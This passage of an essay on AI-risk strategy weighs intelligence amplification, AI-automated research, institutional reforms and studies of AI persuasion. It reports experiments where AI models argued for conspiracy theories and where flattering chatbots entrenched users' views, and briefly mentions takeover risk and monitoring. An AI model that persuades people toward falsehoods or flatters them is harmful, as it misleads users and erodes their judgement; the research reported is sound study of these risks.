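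He divides capability research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work with large training runs, and is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time. Blue research looks for new ideas, and he thinks it brings AGI closer in the long run. Amplification would probably speed up Blue research more, because a lack of difficult ideas holds it back. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because a theorist with an ordinary computer is harder to find than a data centre. Red research needs less genius, but it offers money and status, which still attract talented people despite years of warnings about AI.

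Regulation would gain much less from intelligence amplification. Explaining the danger to politicians takes patient legwork, and most politicians' intelligence would not have been amplified, so they would need as long as ever to understand the issue and negotiate rules. If AI developers got too far ahead of them, control might fail suddenly, as control of tax evasion sometimes does.

Alignment research would gain, but perhaps less than capability research. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons:

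- Capability researchers can run many experiments and quickly see what works. He thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in actual AGIs.
- A new training method combines with many existing systems, so one idea soon leads to others. Progress in alignment often means learning that a whole class of solutions can't work.
- Capability researchers can easily work on separate projects. Alignment researchers each have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can look in the right place.
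- Alignment may depend more on wisdom, patience and willingness to find one's own mistakes, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts technical problem-solving.

He concludes that alignment gains most from having more extremely intelligent people, while capability research also gains from having more people who are only somewhat cleverer. If so, mild amplification, such as embryo selection, is the worst kind for the race between alignment and capability research. The large increases in intelligence that might favour alignment would also take longest to develop safely.

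Amplification might backfire in other ways. AI companies might hurry for fear that more intelligent people would replace or stop them. Governments and families who ignored objections to amplification might also tend to ignore objections to AGI. People who grew up as the cleverest in the world might become overconfident, and if they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake.

Arguments over amplification could also distract countries from regulating AI. Benson-Tilsen points out that the risk of disruption provides an answer to the reversal test. Existing institutions have adapted to people of roughly present ability, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. That makes the present level less of a coincidence than Bostrom and Ord's test implies, though it is a better argument for gradual change than for no change.

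His most general worry is that amplification would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be dangerous, but might do little harm if given an adult's self-control too. A reader supported this by observing that millions of people are cleverer than an ordinary AI safety researcher and almost none of them work on AI risk, so perhaps intelligence hardly improves strategic judgement.

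Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategy needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence still helps people who have those traits. It can also partly make up for their absence, though a large gain in intelligence compensates for only a small lack of them. He thinks amplification is still very valuable, but that parents and society would have to help the children develop judgement. The reader's observation is fairly weak evidence about extreme intelligence, because people may ignore AI risk for many reasons, such as having a good job elsewhere. It is better evidence against assuming that amplified people would choose alignment without encouragement.

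The list deliberately collects one side of the argument, so it doesn't show that amplification would be harmful. But given those arguments and the effect of a late start, the funder would need to expect an unusually large benefit to alignment to justify paying for amplification. A programme that only raises average intelligence probably wouldn't provide that benefit.

### When machines do the capability research

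If AI systems do most capability research, adding clever people to it will matter less. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work went, so Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI is more useful here.

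If capability research runs 1.7 times as fast, advanced AI arrives in 11.8 years instead of 20. A treaty that takes 12 years would come slightly too late, and the 30 years of alignment work would have to go more than two and a half times as fast to finish in time. AI can speed up alignment work too, but if agents did half of it instantly and couldn't help with the other half, the remaining 15 years would still be too long.

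Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this problem in more detail. In the model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Better AI models speed up capability research so much that, by the end of the period, the same computing power advances capability ten times as fast as at the start. In the main scenario, safety research gets no comparable boost.

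Gan then asks whether the company could keep the monthly risk below a limit without finishing more than a year late. Safety research would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the estimated productivity, this would take about 17 months even if the company put all its computing power into safety. Development can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no policy can meet both limits.

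Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan's scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the figures are mainly useful for showing what would need to be measured. They also show why deliberate delay helps only if researchers can use the extra time well.

Automation strengthens one part of the case for human intelligence amplification. Suppose that human thinking accounts for 90% of the time alignment still needs, but only 20% of the time capability needs, because machines do the rest. Doubling the speed of human thinking would then cut the time alignment needs from 30 years to 16.5, and the time capability needs from 20 years to only 18, so alignment would be finished first. But the faster thinkers would have to be available from the start, and amplified children would not be available until long after the machines.

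Tools that help people think could arrive in time to make advanced AI safer, but they would have to help alignment researchers much more than capability researchers. A general research assistant probably wouldn't do that. A tool for finding hidden errors in safety evidence is more likely to, because capability researchers need such a tool less. They can often just run the system and see whether it works.

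### Whether safety work can make things worse

The same question applies to alignment research. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, so research that makes AI safer may also bring in money for building more powerful AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may be dangerous even when they work.

They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

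1. A safety failure will happen. (Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

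It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to reject. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't gradually become more dangerous.

An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep ever more powerful systems safe forever, but they don't show that safety must fail before people learn to limit the systems' power or decide to stop increasing it.

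The argument also assumes that an early failure would stop development for good. Suppose that a failure today would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill eight billion. If today's failure would permanently prevent the later one, safety work that only postponed failure would be a terrible mistake. But companies might fix the fault and carry on. If the early failure had only a 10% chance of stopping them permanently, doing no safety work would leave a 90% chance of the later catastrophe. Safety work would then be the better choice if it reduced that chance below 90%.

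Cappelen and colleagues answer an objection about what people learn from failures by saying that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. This overlooks the value of the time between failures. A later failure could be worse, but it also gives people longer to finish a treaty or important alignment research, which could decide the result in the simple race.

They are more sympathetic to measures that limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might make her safer overall. Containment and monitoring can do the same for AI. A training method that only stops a model from embarrassing its developer may be more like chalk, which helps her climb higher but doesn't help once she falls.

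The funder can judge such projects by whether they improve alignment's odds in its race with capability. A project that speeds up alignment by 20% and capability by 10% does improve them, although alignment still loses because it takes 25 years and capability takes 18.2. If the percentages are reversed, the project does harm. Alignment is a much smaller field, so the same amount of help usually speeds it up by a larger percentage, which is a good reason to expect most alignment research to improve its odds. The funder should be most careful with results that a company would immediately use to sell a more powerful model, and can more safely pay for research that would help the company recognise when not to build one.

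## Whether institutions can be improved deliberately, and how fast

So far, the hypothetical funder has assumed that her government reform takes ten years and then works. Past reforms give some idea of whether that is reasonable. For each one, it is useful to ask whether it improved decisions, whether other institutions adopted it, and how long that took.

It also matters whether a reform tries to improve an institution's aims, its predictions about the consequences of its choices, or how reliably it carries out its decisions. Forecasting tournaments improve predictions. Citizens' assemblies mostly affect aims, by showing politicians what ordinary people want after they have thought about a subject. Making a central bank independent improves execution, because politicians then find it harder to abandon a goal they already claim to have.

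### Forecasting works, and governments hardly use it

The best experimental evidence comes from a tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid five university-based groups to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project won, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project.

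Over two years, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 of them to work alone, alone but able to see what others predicted, or in teams of up to 25. They also randomly assigned each person to a course on probability, a course on imagining different scenarios, or no course. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the 60 best forecasters were called superforecasters and worked in five teams.

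Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes it is

2 × (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year, for questions that were open for at least a month.

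| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, untrained people working alone scored 0.39, where lower is better. Trained teams scored 0.28 (28% lower) and superforecasters scored 0.19 (51% lower). On a question with two outcomes, these scores are what you'd get by giving the actual outcome a probability of 56%, 63% and 69% respectively. That is a good improvement for 45 minutes of training and a website for discussion.

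Random assignment makes the results for training and teamwork fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters are harder to interpret, because Mellers and colleagues chose them for their past success. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. An official who joined such a team might not improve nearly as much.

The questions were also open for only 102 days on average, so the tournament is weak evidence about how well people can predict events ten years away. Even over a few months, rare events surprised everyone. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. Then in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.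 Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

Enthusiasts often add that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced this claim to a comparison that didn't isolate superforecasters. It set the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which drew on thousands of ordinary participants, against a prediction market for intelligence staff. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. When both groups' forecasts came from prediction markets, the project's participants did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the participants' forecasts did notably worse. So part of the advantage came from a better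 way of combining forecasts, which a government could apply to its own analysts' judgements.

It isn't even certain that the analysts' market beat ordinary intelligence reports, as Mandel argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. Reports tend to use words like "likely", so researchers asked readers to guess what probability the writers had in mind. The better a reader was at forecasting, the more accurate the reports looked based on that reader's guesses. The correlation was 0.98, though across only five readers, so the comparison may have measured the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

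Still, there was enough evidence to justify using crowd forecasts alongside traditional analysis, but the agencies that paid for the research hardly used them. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about why. The analysts' prediction market ran from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it a total of 10 to 20 times. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the Good Judgment Project's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the project's training course.

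Sixty per cent of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and some may have feared a record of their mistakes. No office took lasting responsibility for the market either. The National Intelligence Council took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, which exists to do research rather than run permanent services. Fifty-six per cent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48% said people didn't know that the forecasts were accurate. One analyst had assumed that participants were bored colleagues without a real job. Only 8% blamed software that was hard to use.

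These percentages come from a question about how to make future programmes last, so they are better evidence of what insiders would change than of what went wrong. Many interviewees thought a single senior champion would be enough. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, while others expected that to become a formality.

Some of the indifference may be reasonable. One interviewee said most major foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss it would prevent is higher than its cost divided by the size of that loss. If preventing a $100 billion loss costs $10 billion, a minister should pay at either probability, so a better forecast wouldn't change her decision. If it costs $30 billion, she should pay only at 40%, so her decision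 depends on the forecast.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, on the value of accurate forecasts. He says a gain of one percentage point in accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. His estimate holds only if better forecasts would have changed a decision about those wars.

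For a while Britain looked more promising. Its government ran a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. INFER (2023), an American platform that worked with it, reported that it had about 2,000 forecasters. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) asked whether it might be a model for success. Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, although Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries* that the work may start again. INFER moved to RAND, which has closed it too. RAND has continued to publish work on how to fit forecasting into intelligence analysis, such as *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026).

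Finding out how to make people better forecasters took two years, but fifteen years after the tournament began, neither government has made the method an established part of its work. A funder who wants better forecasts to affect decisions about AI should therefore spend less on improving the forecasts and more on finding officials who have promised to use them.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's, the best-known example, first met in October 2016. The following April, most of its members voted to recommend allowing abortion for any reason early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The referendum came 19 months after the assembly first met, which is very fast for constitutional change.

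The assembly can't take all the credit, because Irish opinion had been moving for years. Agreement in an assembly also doesn't guarantee agreement outside it. A later Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about women and the family, and in March 2024 voters rejected both resulting amendments by large majorities. The government had changed the assembly's wording on care, so voters were partly judging the government's version.

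The evidence is stronger that deliberation changes participants' minds. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and surveyed a control group who stayed at home. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to about 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. It is encouraging that the participants moved closer together after hearing more evidence, but this doesn't prove that their new opinions were better. Opinions about immigration can't be scored for accuracy, as forecasts can with the Brier score.

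The reported share of recommendations that governments enact depends a lot on who counts them. In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had data on this for 55 of the nearly 300 assemblies and similar processes it had found. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. These figures probably overstate the influence of such processes, because authorities may be keener to report on the ones they followed. Authorities also choose the questions, and may ask for advice they already intend to take.

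France's climate convention shows that a government may reject or weaken advice that is expensive to follow. The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and his government weakened or dropped many others. In early 2021 the members met again and rated the government's uptake of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

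Assemblies appeal to the funder mainly because they are quick. An assembly on AI could report within a year and might tell a government how much risk the public will accept. But it would have little effect unless the government had already decided to listen.

### Making central banks independent

Few structural reforms have results as easy to measure as central bank independence. The theory behind it dates from 1977. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise before an election, because cutting interest rates creates jobs for a while. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Giving control of interest rates to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss makes the promise believable.

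In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

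Economists disagree about whether central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation will both keep inflation low and make their central banks independent. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. In New Zealand, inflation had already fallen a long way from its 1987 peak of almost 19% when the country passed its law making the central bank independent in 1989.

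Britain provides better evidence of cause and effect. On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, the new government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Within weeks, the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices had fallen by roughly half a percentage point. British bankers can't have become more hostile to inflation in that time, so Posen's explanation doesn't explain the fall. But bond prices reflect the inflation investors expected, not actual inflation, and inflation fell in other countries in the 1990s too. Independence probably reduced inflation, but by less than the comparison between countries suggests.

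Dozens of other countries had also adopted some version of the reform by the end of the 1990s, partly because the European Union made it a condition of joining the euro. That was about twenty years after the theory appeared, but the British law took effect only 13 months after the announcement, so most of the delay was in waiting for politicians to want the reform.

This suggests a different way to estimate how long the funder's own reform would take. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a government that wants the reform, which then takes one year to carry out. The chance of finishing within five years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and within ten years it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A single estimate of ten years leaves out the chances of finishing early and of never finishing. On these assumptions, drafting the reform in advance saves little time unless someone is also working to find or create a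 government that wants it.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Future people can't vote, and some philosophers want institutions that would represent them. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill give three sets of reasons why governments neglect the distant future. Politicians lack good information about it, they care more about people alive now, and elections every two to five years reward them for benefits that voters can see before the next election. John and MacAskill propose four remedies.

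Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and choose their own subjects. The US Office of Technology Assessment did similar work for Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports between useful and very useful. One analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Neither figure shows clearly that the office improved decisions. Staff can rate a report highly and still ignore it, and a collapse in oil prices in the mid-1980s had already made synthetic fuels look like a bad investment.

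A futures assembly would be a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people that advises on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. John and MacAskill say no government has tried this. The record of ordinary citizens' assemblies suggests that members would take the job seriously, but people who become more willing to compromise with political opponents through an assembly don't necessarily care more about people living in 2200.

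Posterity impact statements would require legislators to publish the long-term effects of important bills, much as developers already publish the environmental effects of a new road. A British bill that never became law would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill would prefer to set no time limit and not to discount effects merely because they are distant. They also consider making legislators pay an insurance premium for the expected damage, but no insurer has a record of 25-year forecasts to base the price on. A statement about a law on data centres would depend mostly on when transformative AI arrives, and informed people disagree about that by decades.

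One proposal is an upper house to represent future generations, made up of randomly chosen citizens and perhaps some experts, which could block any law passed by the lower house. Members' pensions would depend on how well things had turned out decades later, possibly as judged by the members then serving. John and MacAskill call this speculative and expect such reforms to take decades or centuries. If later members did the judging, the pensions would reward members for pleasing their successors, who might have bad judgement or simply agree to be generous. The reform would also probably come too late to affect how people build transformative AI.

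The record of existing bodies is discouraging. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with strong powers are too partisan to survive a change of government, and that reformers should start with advisory ones. Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Congress also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which could only advise, after the Republicans won control of it in 1994.

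Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. Its leader cited the cost and the environmental damage, so nobody knows how much the commissioner's opposition contributed.

Independent central banks have more power than any of these offices for future generations and have lasted longer. One likely reason is that lenders lose money if a government undermines its central bank, and they react at once. Nobody suffers so visibly when a government closes an office for future generations. Such an office may need allies who benefit from it now, perhaps finance ministries that want protection from expensive disasters.

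### Better at what?

An institution that gets better at achieving its goals can do more harm. *Improving institutional decision-making*, a framework for choosing which institutions to help, warns against improvements that benefit an institution but make the world worse. A reader added that people inside an organisation soon learn whether a decision was good for the organisation, but learn much later, if ever, whether it was good for the world.

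A crude formula shows why this matters:

benefit = a × q × s

An institution's effect can be scored as a × q × s, where a is how well its aims match the public good (negative if they conflict), q is how well it makes and carries out decisions, and s is how much power it has. Suppose a health agency has a = 0.5 and s = 1, an AI company racing to build a dangerous system has a = −0.5 and s = 3, and q is 1 for both. Their combined score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. A forecasting tool that raises q by 20% for both lowers the total to −1.2, while giving the tool only to the health agency raises the total from −1 to −0.9.

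A general-purpose tool therefore amplifies whatever its users are already doing, so it is beneficial if they do more good than harm. Most institutions probably do, since they exist to benefit somebody and usually don't set out to hurt anyone. But a few very powerful institutions may do most of the harm. The assumption that good institutions will adopt better tools first also seems optimistic, since many well-meaning organisations are slow and many ruthless ones are efficient.

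The formula treats aims and accuracy as separate, but they aren't always. Better forecasts might slow down a company that is racing because it underestimates the risk of an AI takeover, but a company that knows the risk and accepts it would use them to race more effectively. So the funder should ask whether the harm she is worried about comes from a mistake or from an incentive. Improving accuracy helps with mistakes, but if the problem is an incentive, she needs to change the institution's aims or the rules it works under.

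Changing an institution's aims is difficult because people disagree about what the aims should be, and because an institution is less likely to welcome outsiders who want to change its purpose than outsiders who offer it better information. It is safer to help only institutions whose duties already match the public good. For example, it would be better to help a regulator responsible for testing AI models than a ministry responsible for winning an AI race.

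### How long AI institutions have taken

The European Union's AI Act is one measure of how long a serious law about AI takes. Governments can also act without waiting for a law, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute.

| Step | Date | Time since it began |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | – |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
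| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Deferred duties for high-risk systems begin | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| Britain announces an AI taskforce | April 2023 | – |
| The taskforce becomes an institute | November 2023 | 7 months |

The high-risk duties cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. Most of them should have started in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, just before they were due. The Commission had also consulted on the law for more than a year before proposing it, so the table flatters the EU somewhat. (The Act's first prohibitions did take effect earlier, in February 2025.)

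The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, because it came 19 months before ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they are now the rules that matter most for advanced AI. A law proposed at the end of 2026 that took equally long would become enforceable in the spring of 2032. Under the lead-time discount, it would keep nearly 80% of its value on Ord's forecast but less than half on Kokotajlo's.

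The British government moved faster because it needed no new law. It had an initial £100 million, a department that could hire people, and a prime minister who cared about the subject, the kind of senior champion that Samotin and colleagues' interviewees had wanted for forecasting. The institute survived a change of government in 2024.

There is some evidence that the British institute improves decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute and its American counterpart had found in tests. The idea also spread quickly. The United States announced an institute in the same week as Britain, and several other countries followed within about a year.

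The British institute tests models with companies' permission and can't demand access to a model or stop its release. The European Commission, by contrast, can now demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Institutes that politicians create quickly can also change quickly. In 2025 the US government removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a mission that put more weight on innovation and national security.

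### Narrow institutions as a middle course

An institute that tests AI models has a narrower scope than a reform of government and a broader one than a single alignment project. It studies one subject, but its findings can inform regulators, companies and diplomats. It can also start work within a year. The evidence so far suggests that people can deliberately create this kind of institution even if AI timelines are short.

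Narrow institutions depend on somebody having correctly guessed where the danger will be, a weakness that people who prefer to build general capacity would expect. An institute designed to test chatbots might miss a danger that comes from thousands of agents working together, or from a government misusing a perfectly obedient AI. A broad mandate with specialised staff reduces this problem, because the staff can change what they test without a new law.

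Institutes that test AI models also depend on someone acting on what they find. Suppose an institute has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model before release, and that if it does, there is a 25% chance that anyone stops the release. Then 20% of dangerous releases would be stopped. Better tests that raised the chance of detection to 90% would increase that to 22.5%, while legal powers that raised the chance of a detected model being stopped to 50% would increase it to 40%.

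So broader reform is still needed, but a narrow institution shows which part to do first. The funder could support more testers straight away and pay lawyers to draft the powers those testers would need, so that the drafts are ready if a government wants them. This is a much smaller project than improving how a whole government makes decisions, and it could be useful within one or two years, even if the powers take five.

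## What the evidence says about AI tools for reasoning and coordination

Douglas's plan can work only if AI tools improve both individuals' beliefs and groups' decisions. There is much more evidence about beliefs, partly because it is easier to find many people who hold a false belief than many ministries facing the same decision.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, which psychologists used to think was rare. Each of the 2,190 American believers in the study described a theory, gave reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory or, in the control group,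 discussed something neutral.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first group again after two months and found no sign that the effect had faded.

To find out why it works, the same three researchers recruited 2,193 people for two new experiments (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

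| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse than the original, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. The AI seems to succeed mostly because it can supply the relevant facts about almost any theory, which no human debunker can do.

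The effect is smaller when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment, run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, and by about 6 points more than among people who just read a list of known facts.

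The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, treated participants were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. A month after the Kirk experiment, treated participants were just as suspicious as the others about an attack on a church, though they believed slightly less in conspiracies in general. This is a limitation for AI policy, because officials may have to decide how to respond to a dangerous system when hardly anyone knows what it has done.

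Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on some very old prejudices. All of these experiments come from overlapping teams, so a replication by unconnected researchers would be more informative than another by the same people.

### The same abilities can mislead

An AI that is good at changing people's minds can change them in either direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of nearly all its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary version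 of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and almost as effectively.

But when the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote a conspiracy fell to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk one hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. AI can therefore be more persuasive for true claims than for false ones, but only if developers design it that way.

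Participants who talked to the AI that misled them also found it more collaborative, thought its arguments were stronger, and trusted AI more afterwards than those who talked to the debunking version. This may be because the misleading AI agreed with something they already partly believed.

Studies of flattery have found the same preference. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, a flattering AI left people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated it more highly than an AI that didn't flatter them, and were keener to use it again. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Their participants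 tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as biased. A minister who chose an AI adviser by how helpful it felt could easily pick one that flattered them.

AI is now more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue, sometimes one the debaters had picked as easy to defend. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's agreement, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

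| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

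The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied. So the method that makes AI good at correcting conspiracy theories, supplying many relevant facts, works nearly as well with claims that only look like facts.

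These effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The debunking effect lasted better, but it was measured after only two months, and people may hear fewer arguments afterwards about the moon landings than about politics.

### Forecasting

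Accurate forecasts are harder to fake than good arguments because they can be checked against what happens. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the top AI systems were about level with superforecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

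One win doesn't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people. The human entrants competed for shares of a $5,000 prize, so some may not have spent long on it, and several AI systems took part, so one of them had a fair chance of getting lucky. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But he has changed his mind in the past year and now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he attributes largely to how much it can read. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

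Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to improve gradually, but think superforecasters are still better at conditional questions.

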